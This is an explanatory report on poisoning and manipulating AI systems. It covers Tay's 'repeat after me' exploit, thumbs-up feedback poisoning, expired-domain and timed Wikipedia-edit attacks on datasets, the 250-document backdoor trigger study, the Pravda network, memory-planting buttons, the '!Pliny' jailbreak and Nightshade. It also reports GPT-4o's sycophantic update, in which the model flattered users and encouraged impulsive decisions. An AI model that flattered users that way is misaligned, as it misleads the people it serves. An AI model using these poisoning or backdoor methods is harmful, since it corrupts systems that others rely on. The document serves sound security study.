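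The fullest timeline comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board began at 11:00 that morning, and for several hours people there provoked the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user accidentally found that the command "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever came next. Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* described how users also misused a picture game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and wrote a caption over it. People sent it photographs of Hitler.

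Tay's posts soon included a call for genocide, praise of Hitler and an insult aimed at Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of the Gamergate harassment campaign. According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, the bot signed off shortly after midnight, having posted more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft deleted the worst of them. A week later, it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that the bot got stuck replying to itself, sending "You are too fast, please take a rest" to more than 200,000 followers several times a second. Microsoft then took it offline again.

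Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. It first said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", in a statement Fortune (2016) printed on 24 March. A spokesperson then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in a statement to Popular Science (*Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*). On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post and blamed a "critical oversight". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not say what Microsoft had overlooked.

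### Was Tay poisoned?

In the usual account, which MITRE gives in its ATLAS catalogue, users coordinated to feed Tay racist language through "repeat after me", which skewed its training data, and the bot then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. The eCampusOntario textbook chapter *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* also uses Tay as an example of users manipulating a learning process.

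A chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. The Verge searched Tay's tweets at the time and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. Thomas thought "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule that Microsoft's developers had forgotten to remove. He later argued that the rule came from ALICE, an open-source library for building scripted chatbots, and the security blog flyingpenguin endorsed that argument in *Repeat After Me*. Neither had seen the code, so both were inferring this from Tay's behaviour.

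MITRE's account also requires Tay to have repeated the copied text later, in conversations with other people. Thomas at first assumed that this had happened, but he then looked for examples, found none, and corrected his post the same day. His search was informal, and many of the worst tweets survived only as screenshots that could have left out the command.

Tay also gave some offensive replies without the command. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up". These replies are the best candidates for learned behaviour, but they don't show who taught Tay. A program that assembles sentences from a large stock of public text can produce both before any user has influenced it. Thomas read the Gervais reply this way, as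 a grammatical sentence that joined related words wrongly.

Changes in Tay's answers during the day are no better as evidence. The bot replied "i think i do" in an exchange about Gamergate and later sent several people nearly identical messages condemning the campaign. The Washington Post suspected that Microsoft's staff, who included an editorial team, had intervened.

There is still some reason to think Tay reused what people told it. Microsoft advertised the ability, and MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) described a system designed to incorporate text from its conversations, though it objected to calling this "learning". But a bot can save users' sentences and look them up later without changing any trained weights. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine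 and not AI.

Microsoft could have settled the question with its logs, but it never disclosed how Tay stored or used conversations, whether the bot retrained at all during its 16 hours online, what public data it started from, or whether "repeat after me" was a built-in rule or learned behavior. Thomas quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News who had logs for a much smaller bot. It turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on, and he used the logs to trace the change to one vitriolic user.

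Tay was therefore an observed attack that harmed both the people it insulted and Microsoft's reputation. The documented method was a command that let strangers write the bot's tweets. Data poisoning may have added to the damage, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that it did.

### From live learning to later training

Most chatbots now keep their weights fixed while people talk to them. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT learns its weights in training and then uses them to generate each answer. A user who gets such a model to produce an offensive reply changes the text of one conversation, and perhaps the assistant's stored memory, but not the model other people use.

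Users can still influence a chatbot's weights when a company trains the next version on stored conversations and ratings. King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appear to train on their users' chats. Many services also let users rate each answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Weeks and Cheruvu (2023) conducted a laboratory study of an attack on chatbots that are retrained on their conversations with users. A hostile program chats with a deployed bot and steers the conversation towards abuse. After the developer retrains the bot on its stored conversations, it gives ordinary users toxic replies. The attack resembles MITRE's account of Tay, except that a round of training comes between the hostile chats and the toxic replies.

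That attacker supplies part of the text the bot trains on. Rating buttons give a user less control, because the user can only approve or reject answers the model wrote.

### Planting a false fact with a thumbs-up

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found a way around this limit in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). For example, an attacker might want a model to say that an invented African animal called a wag is real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply that the wag lives in the jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker clicks thumbs-up whenever the model gives the false reply. If the company trains on those ratings, the model may later give the false answer to people who never mention a coin.

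Most of the tests used a training method called KTO, which learns from single ratings. It adjusts the model to reduce the average of

1 − σ(fβ[r − z₀]), where r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability before this round of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the ratings count, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall. A thumbs-up therefore makes the model more likely to give that answer.

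The coin matters because the attacker can approve the false answer only if the model sometimes gives it, and training can make that answer more likely only if the model doesn't already give it every time. In a simplified case with two possible answers, the model gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can then approve it in a fraction p of attempts, and each approval moves the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. This product is 0.25 for a fair coin but only about 0.05 when the model gives the false answer 95% of the time.

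Real models follow the instruction fairly well. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time. Of the two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time, and Zephyr-7B, which was used for the main results, included it in 68% of its replies.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack rather than targeting a real service. They wrote a script to build the feedback records, mixing the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, and trained Zephyr on the mixture. The standard mixture had 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. They then asked the trained model about the planted subject without the coin instruction, sometimes having it choose between a true and a false answer and sometimes leaving the question open.

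| What the attacker planted | Poisoned answer chosen from two options | Poisoned answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, coin flip only | Rose from 5% to 51% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings |
| Invented animal, coin flip followed by the target question | Rose from 5% to 65% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings |
| False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings |
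| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The insecure code is the most worrying result. The planted setting, verify=False, stops a Python program from checking whether a website's security certificate is genuine, so an eavesdropper can intercept the traffic. After training, the model used it in 60% of its answers to open coding requests. The model could already produce this setting before training, and the ratings only made it do so more often. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely moved, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably have missed the change.

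The planted facts were much weaker than the multiple-choice figures suggest. People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared sentences. When the question was open, the model reverted to its earlier answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. With DPO, another common training method, which learns from pairs of answers, the rates were 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main results, but both rates are far below 51% or 65%.

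They also found that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model the same way, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. One in a hundred was the lowest share they tested, and a popular chatbot collects far more than 10,000 ratings, so it is unclear whether a few hundred clicks could affect a service of that size.

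A company also has defences that the experiment left out. The attack prompts are conspicuous, since few people ask a chatbot to flip a coin and then recite one of two statements about the Federal Reserve. The company could find them by searching its stored prompts, and it could cap each user's contribution, as with spam reports.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings have already changed a product used by hundreds of millions of people, without any attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

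OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, so training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable.

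OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. The model did well on the usual evaluations, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and released it because of that result. But such trials count thumbs-up clicks among their measures, so this one probably favoured the same fault as the training.

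The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took only about a day because it had kept the old weights. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would hold back a launch over behavioural problems.

This is good evidence that ordinary users' clicks can affect a major product's weights and change its manner, but weaker evidence of how much the clicks did on their own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, listed fresher data and changes to memory as possible contributors, and published no test that separated their effects. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

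The episode also does not show that an attacker could do the same. The ratings changed the model because many users shared a mild preference. Someone trying to plant a false claim would have to outweigh those users' ratings or escape their notice, and would also have to overcome the other reward signals, including the one for correctness.

### Hostile campaigns against current chatbots

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately corrupting a current commercial chatbot's weights through ratings or conversations. Tay remains the standard example, although it is ten years old and may not have involved poisoned weights.

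Such campaigns may still have taken place without being reported, because companies keep the ratings private. Google disclosed the false reports at Gmail, but a chatbot company in the same position could choose not to.

Attackers also have practical reasons to avoid poisoning a chatbot through its ratings. Unlike a spammer, someone who rates a chatbot's answers may wait months for the next version, and even then can't tell whether the company used those ratings. Changing a web page that the chatbot retrieves, or planting text in its memory, can work the same day.

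## Web pages written or altered to reach training data

Anyone can publish a web page, but getting that page into a particular model's training data is harder. Most poisoning research assumes an attacker who can already change part of the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could be sure of getting content into a dataset. The attacker can buy expired domains that the dataset still links to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before Wikipedia makes a downloadable copy of its content.

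### Buying the domains behind an image dataset

LAION-400M, a dataset used to train image models, consists of web addresses and captions for 408 million pictures. Anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the original sites. Publishing addresses instead of pictures saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but the pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. When a domain's owner stops paying the annual fee, anyone can buy the domain and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users download a different picture from the one the dataset's makers saw.

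To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Expired domains held 0.71% of LAION-400M, or about 2.9 million pictures. When the researchers checked a newer dataset, COYO-700M, on the day of its release, $1,000 would already buy 0.1% of it, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had lapsed in that time.

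They then ranked the available domains by cost per picture and added up the prices, starting with the cheapest. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,800 pictures, cost no more than $60 a year at July 2023 prices, about 0.15 cents per picture. The cost per picture is so low because a buyer pays for the domain, however many pictures it hosts. If a domain costs $12 a year, for example, $60 buys five, and each would need to host about 8,200 of the listed pictures.

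The attacker controls the pictures but not their captions, which are fixed in the list. In a laboratory experiment, the team therefore searched the domains that $1,000 could buy for pictures with suitable captions. They replaced those pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that learns to match images with text. Replacing 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give one chosen image the label they wanted in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they got a safety filter to classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These attacks need far fewer pictures than $60 would buy, but the cheapest domains may not have pictures with the right captions.

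The researchers bought six domains per dataset and recorded requests to them for twelve months. Their server answered every image request with "not found", so they poisoned nothing. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary traffic, they looked for IP addresses that requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They showed on the live web that they had the necessary access, but showed the effect of poisoning on a model only in the laboratory.

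They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains that had changed both owner and pictures since a dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten pictures. Its new owner, a domain trader, served an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, about 180 million pictures had changed in some way. The team inspected a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious, though a small or careful attack could have escaped that check.

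### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids mass copying of its live site and instead publishes snapshots, which model developers use as training data. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be removed before a snapshot captures it. But if the edit is present when the snapshot program reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for an edit timed to be captured before it is removed.

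The timing is predictable. The snapshot takes nearly a day, and several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady speed. An attacker can therefore estimate the time tᵢ at which a program will reach article i from the previous snapshot:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start time of the current snapshot, which Wikipedia publishes live, and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times for the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes into the previous snapshot, it will reach that article at about the same point in the current one. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Since the true times were also uncertain by about 30 minutes, the researchers assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copying. About 32% of the corrections they studied took longer than an hour.

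From these figures they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate is far below 32% because they made two assumptions unfavorable to the attacker. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time the program might have copied the page, and they gave volunteers until the latest possible time to remove it. But the calculation leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, which would stop anyone from trying this on every article. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median estimate was 8.2%.

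All of this came from public edit records. The researchers made no edits because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia, so the 6.5% is an untested calculation.

### Which fixes were adopted

Dataset makers can counter split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Users can then discard any download whose hash doesn't match. After hearing from the researchers, maintainers added hashes to LAION-400M, three parts of the larger LAION-5B, and two versions of Conceptual Captions. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

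The hash check protects only users who turn it on, and it discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites often resize and recompress images, which changes their hashes. Requiring exact matches would discard 62% of the pictures still available, which is a strong reason to leave the check off. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

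For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over a day. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a randomly timed edit would have about a 90% chance (1 − 2.5/24) of missing the snapshot. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

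### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison because their training data includes billions of other pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

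The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary list. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the work that a real attacker could use such a backdoor to stop a chatbot from working whenever it retrieved certain websites.

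The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The team sampled continuations of 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

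The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the documents made up the following shares of the training data.

| Model | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% (1 token in 29,000) | About 7,100 |
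| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% (1 token in 620,000) | About 155,000 |

The larger model was trained on nearly 22 times as much text but took no more poisoned documents to backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that large models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poison. It probably also helps that the trigger never appears in clean text, so no clean text trains the model to ignore it.

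The team got similar results when they continued training Pythia, an existing model, to switch from English to German at a trigger, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead of pre-training data. Thousands of further training steps on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later rounds of training that turn a model into a chatbot, which is an important question for a real attack. The largest model they trained is also small by commercial standards. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or disable safety rules than to produce gibberish. Developers can also easily filter out random tokens, though a more carefully written document might pass.

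The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting access to the training data is the main obstacle for attackers, and that the exact number of documents matters less, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. At the estimated 6.5% success rate for Wikipedia edits, getting 250 passages into a snapshot would take about 3,800 well-timed edits, all containing the same strange word, and Wikipedia's volunteers would very likely notice. Publishing 250 pages on one's own websites is much easier, but the attacker can't be sure that a developer will copy them or keep them after filtering.

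### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a real campaign, has published on a much larger scale. It is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It began in April 2022, and the French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024, tracing it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

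Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The main English one averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The low readership led the American Sunlight Project to suspect that the sites were intended for AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Viginum also found that someone had been inserting links to the sites into Wikipedia articles, according to Ridl, a website about Russian politics.

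The campaign is real, but its purpose is inferred. The operators could also be trying to raise the network's search rankings, and a contractor paid by volume would have reason to publish millions of articles that nobody reads. Dougan produces false stories that the network has carried, but his remark doesn't show what its operators intended.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether ten chatbots would repeat 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to a Pravda article.

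*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates a few weeks later. The team put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times per city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Much of the gap comes from the prompts. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no, which invites the chatbot to check. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation, so a chatbot that failed all of those and no others would still have a 33% misinformation rate. NewsGuard did not publish separate results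 for the three prompt styles. It also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

Question wording can't be the whole explanation, because some chatbots also failed NewsGuard's neutral questions. Four of the ten said yes when asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and they cited Pravda articles. UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally repeated this question and the one about Truth Social in November 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims, which fact-checkers had written about by then.

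### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject mainly finds pages by the people who invented the story. The citations fit this explanation. When the researchers asked three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five questions about obscure claims found only on Pravda sites produced 20 Pravda citations in 160 answers, and five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 14 in another 160.

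Alyukov and colleagues treat this as evidence against grooming, which they think should affect answers on all kinds of subjects. They accept that a campaign could exploit data voids, but think one designed to do so would concentrate on niche topics. However, a propagandist would expect to succeed first where there is least competition, and a network that republishes everything will fill many gaps without aiming at any. The results show that Pravda has little influence where good reporting exists, but they don't show that its output is harmless elsewhere.

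Citation rates also varied widely between products around the 8% average. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 104 answers, or 27%, while Grok cited it six times and ChatGPT and Gemini never did.

Later audits have reported figures from about one in six to seven in ten. ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested 300 queries in five languages and looked for any source attributed to the Russian state. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions that is separate from Pravda. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the study's main results. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that monitors disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

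| Audit | What the questions covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims spread by Pravda, in neutral, leading and hostile wording | 34% of 450 answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, from well-known to obscure | 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim |
| ISD | 300 queries in five languages, some neutral and some hostile | 18% of answers contained Russian state-attributed content |
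| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet | About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI | Contested topics chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage | About 70% of 256 answers repeated contested or false claims |

These numbers can't show whether the problem grew between 2025 and 2026, because each group asked about and counted different things. GDI's high figure is what the data-void explanation predicts for questions chosen this way. ISD found the same effect of wording as the comparison above, with almost a quarter of its hostile queries bringing up Kremlin-attributed sources, against just over 10% of the neutral ones.

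### Did the effect come from training or retrieval?

None of these audits directly separated the effect of training from that of retrieval. However, one chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. Developers need months to train, test and release a model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through a search.

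NewsGuard's account is inconsistent about whether the network affects chatbots through retrieval or training. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) describe the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data." The full report then explains grooming as saturating training data with false text, a different process that the audit did not measure. GDI attributes its results to retrieval.

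Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues but never listed a Pravda site as a source. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or guessed. Its answers to the same question varied more between attempts than the other chatbots' did, which suggests guessing. If a model with search switched off gave details of a Pravda story that weren't in the prompt, that would be better evidence that it had learned them in training, though it might have learned them from the Russian state media that Pravda copies.

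A company can block a website from its search results in an afternoon, and the answers will change at once, although NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new domains. Removing a claim from a model's weights requires training the model again, or training it further to reject the claim. Retrieved falsehoods also come with a link that the reader can inspect, unlike claims learned in training.

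### A hot-dog champion and "Summarize with AI" buttons

Two cases from February 2026 show how quickly outsiders can change an assistant's answers without changing its weights. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

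This live demonstration exploited a data void, since nobody else had ever written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists. The result appeared too quickly for training to be the cause. The demonstration shows that a campaign doesn't need millions of articles if it targets a question no one else has answered. The same trick would be much harder on a subject with plenty of reliable coverage.

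In the second case, Microsoft reported that companies were planting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Some had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found such prompts from 31 companies.

Ordinary businesses have been observed using this attack. One click could save an instruction that biases an assistant's advice weeks later, because the assistant rereads its memory. But each click affects only one user, who can delete the saved instruction. The attack also fails if the assistant doesn't save the instruction or if the instruction never becomes relevant.

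### Has jailbreak text taught later models to misbehave?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. People post jailbreaks on social media and code-sharing sites, where developers collect training data, and some observers believe later models have learned from them. The best-known example is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Users reported that typing "!Pliny", after the pseudonymous jailbreak writer Pliny the Liberator, was enough to make the model stop refusing requests. The proposed explanation is that Pliny's posts on Musk's social network, X, had given Grok's training data many examples of models obeying after his name appeared.

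If so, the name would be working as a backdoor trigger, and the 250-document study makes the idea more plausible than it once seemed. Fans copy popular jailbreaks many times, so a few hundred examples could easily end up in a crawl. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. But they supplied complete examples, each with a harmful question, the trigger and a harmful answer, whereas many jailbreak posts contain only the prompt.

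The screenshots also have simpler possible explanations. The chatbot may have searched the web or X, found the jailbreak and followed it. It may know from ordinary news articles who Pliny is and play along with the role. Or its safety training may be so weak that almost any odd prefix gets past it.

An outsider could test some of these. Running the model with search off and no stored memory would rule out retrieval. Trying many harmful requests with "!Pliny", with similar invented names and with no name would show whether this particular word matters. Souly and colleagues ran a similar check, giving their models near-copies of the trigger to check that only the real one worked. Testing an earlier version of the model whose training data ended before the posts appeared would also help.

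These tests could show that a model had learned something about the name, but not from which documents. To trace it to the posts, someone would have to find them in the training data, train one copy of a model with them and one without, and compare the two copies. Only the developer can do this for a commercial model, but researchers could do it on a smaller scale with a model whose training data is public.

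A researcher could also prepare evidence in advance by inventing a meaningless word, publishing a few hundred pages that link it to some harmless but unusual behaviour, and keeping a dated record of the plan. If a later model showed that behaviour with search off, coincidence would be very unlikely. As of December 2026, neither a test of this kind nor a developer's comparison has publicly confirmed the claim about Grok. Even a confirmed case might not be an attack, because most people who post jailbreaks want to show them off or share them, and any effect on the next model's training may be accidental.

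## Artists' image poisoning and protest poisoning

Some artists alter the pictures they post online so that AI models learn the wrong thing from them. They use two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade, from a research group at the University of Chicago. In 2026, campaigners began asking website owners to do something similar with text and code. Like the Pravda network's operators, the artists and campaigners can only publish web content and hope that developers collect it, but they are much more open about their aims.

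### Glaze protects a style, Nightshade attacks a concept

Someone can imitate a living artist's style by fine-tuning a public image model, such as Stable Diffusion, on 10 to 20 of the artist's works. The Glaze tool is meant to prevent this by adding small changes, which *Glaze* (2023) calls a cloak, to each picture so that the model learns the wrong style. The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but that a model treats as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

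Glaze affects only the fine-tuned copy of a model, not the original. It is designed for cases where most of the pictures used for fine-tuning carry the cloak. The Glaze Project warns that it offers little protection for styles the original model can already imitate well, such as impressionism.

Nightshade is meant to corrupt a concept in the original model for everyone who uses it. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that draws a cat whenever a user asks for a dog. This is data poisoning without a backdoor, because "dog" is an ordinary word, not a secret trigger. According to MediaNama (2024), the team recommends Glaze for every picture an artist posts and calls Nightshade optional.

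### How Nightshade makes a poisoned picture

To attack the concept "dog", the program works as follows.

1. It takes an unrelated concept, such as "cat", as a decoy.
2. From a large collection of captioned pictures, it selects real photographs of dogs whose captions are most clearly about dogs.
3. It asks a public image model for "a photo of a cat" many times. This produces very typical cats, as the model understands them.
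4. It pairs each dog photograph with one of the generated cats and adjusts the photograph's pixels until a model's internal description of it, its features, comes close to the description of the cat.

The photograph keeps its true caption, and to a person it still shows a dog. In mathematical terms, step 4 looks for the change δ that solves

minimise D(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ)) subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here x is the dog photograph, xᵃ is the generated cat, F turns a picture into features, and D is the distance between two sets of features. The limit p controls how visible the change may be, as measured by LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two pictures look to people. The researchers set p to 0.07. Each picture took an average of 94 seconds to process on one graphics card.

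A model that trains on these poisoned pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Ordinary dog photographs vary widely, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned ones all change the model in the same direction.

Shan and colleagues also tried putting dog captions on cat pictures. The attack needed 500 to 1,000 of these pictures. A filter that compares pictures with their captions caught 89% of them, but only 47% of the Nightshade pictures. In both tests, it flagged 10% of the clean pictures.

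### How many pictures it takes

In laboratory experiments, the team trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing ones, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in any of the four. With 50, a classifier labeled 70% to 80% of the images generated for the concept as something else.

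The figure of 100 comes from fairly small training runs. Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned pictures needed grows in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the same and related things, averaging about 2% of that number. The training data for the model trained from scratch had about 2,260 such clean pictures per concept. LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million pictures, has far more, with about 0.1% of it related to "dragon" and 3.28% to "portrait". If the 2% ratio holds at that size, an attack on a model trained on the whole dataset would need roughly 12,500 poisoned pictures for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait".

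In the 250-document study of language models, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. That attack used a trigger that never occurs in clean text, whereas clean pictures of dragons counteract the poisoned ones. An update to an existing model is therefore a much easier target than a new model, because it uses fewer clean pictures. A random batch of 100,000 pictures contains only about 100 with "dog" in the caption, so 100 poisoned pictures would match them in number.

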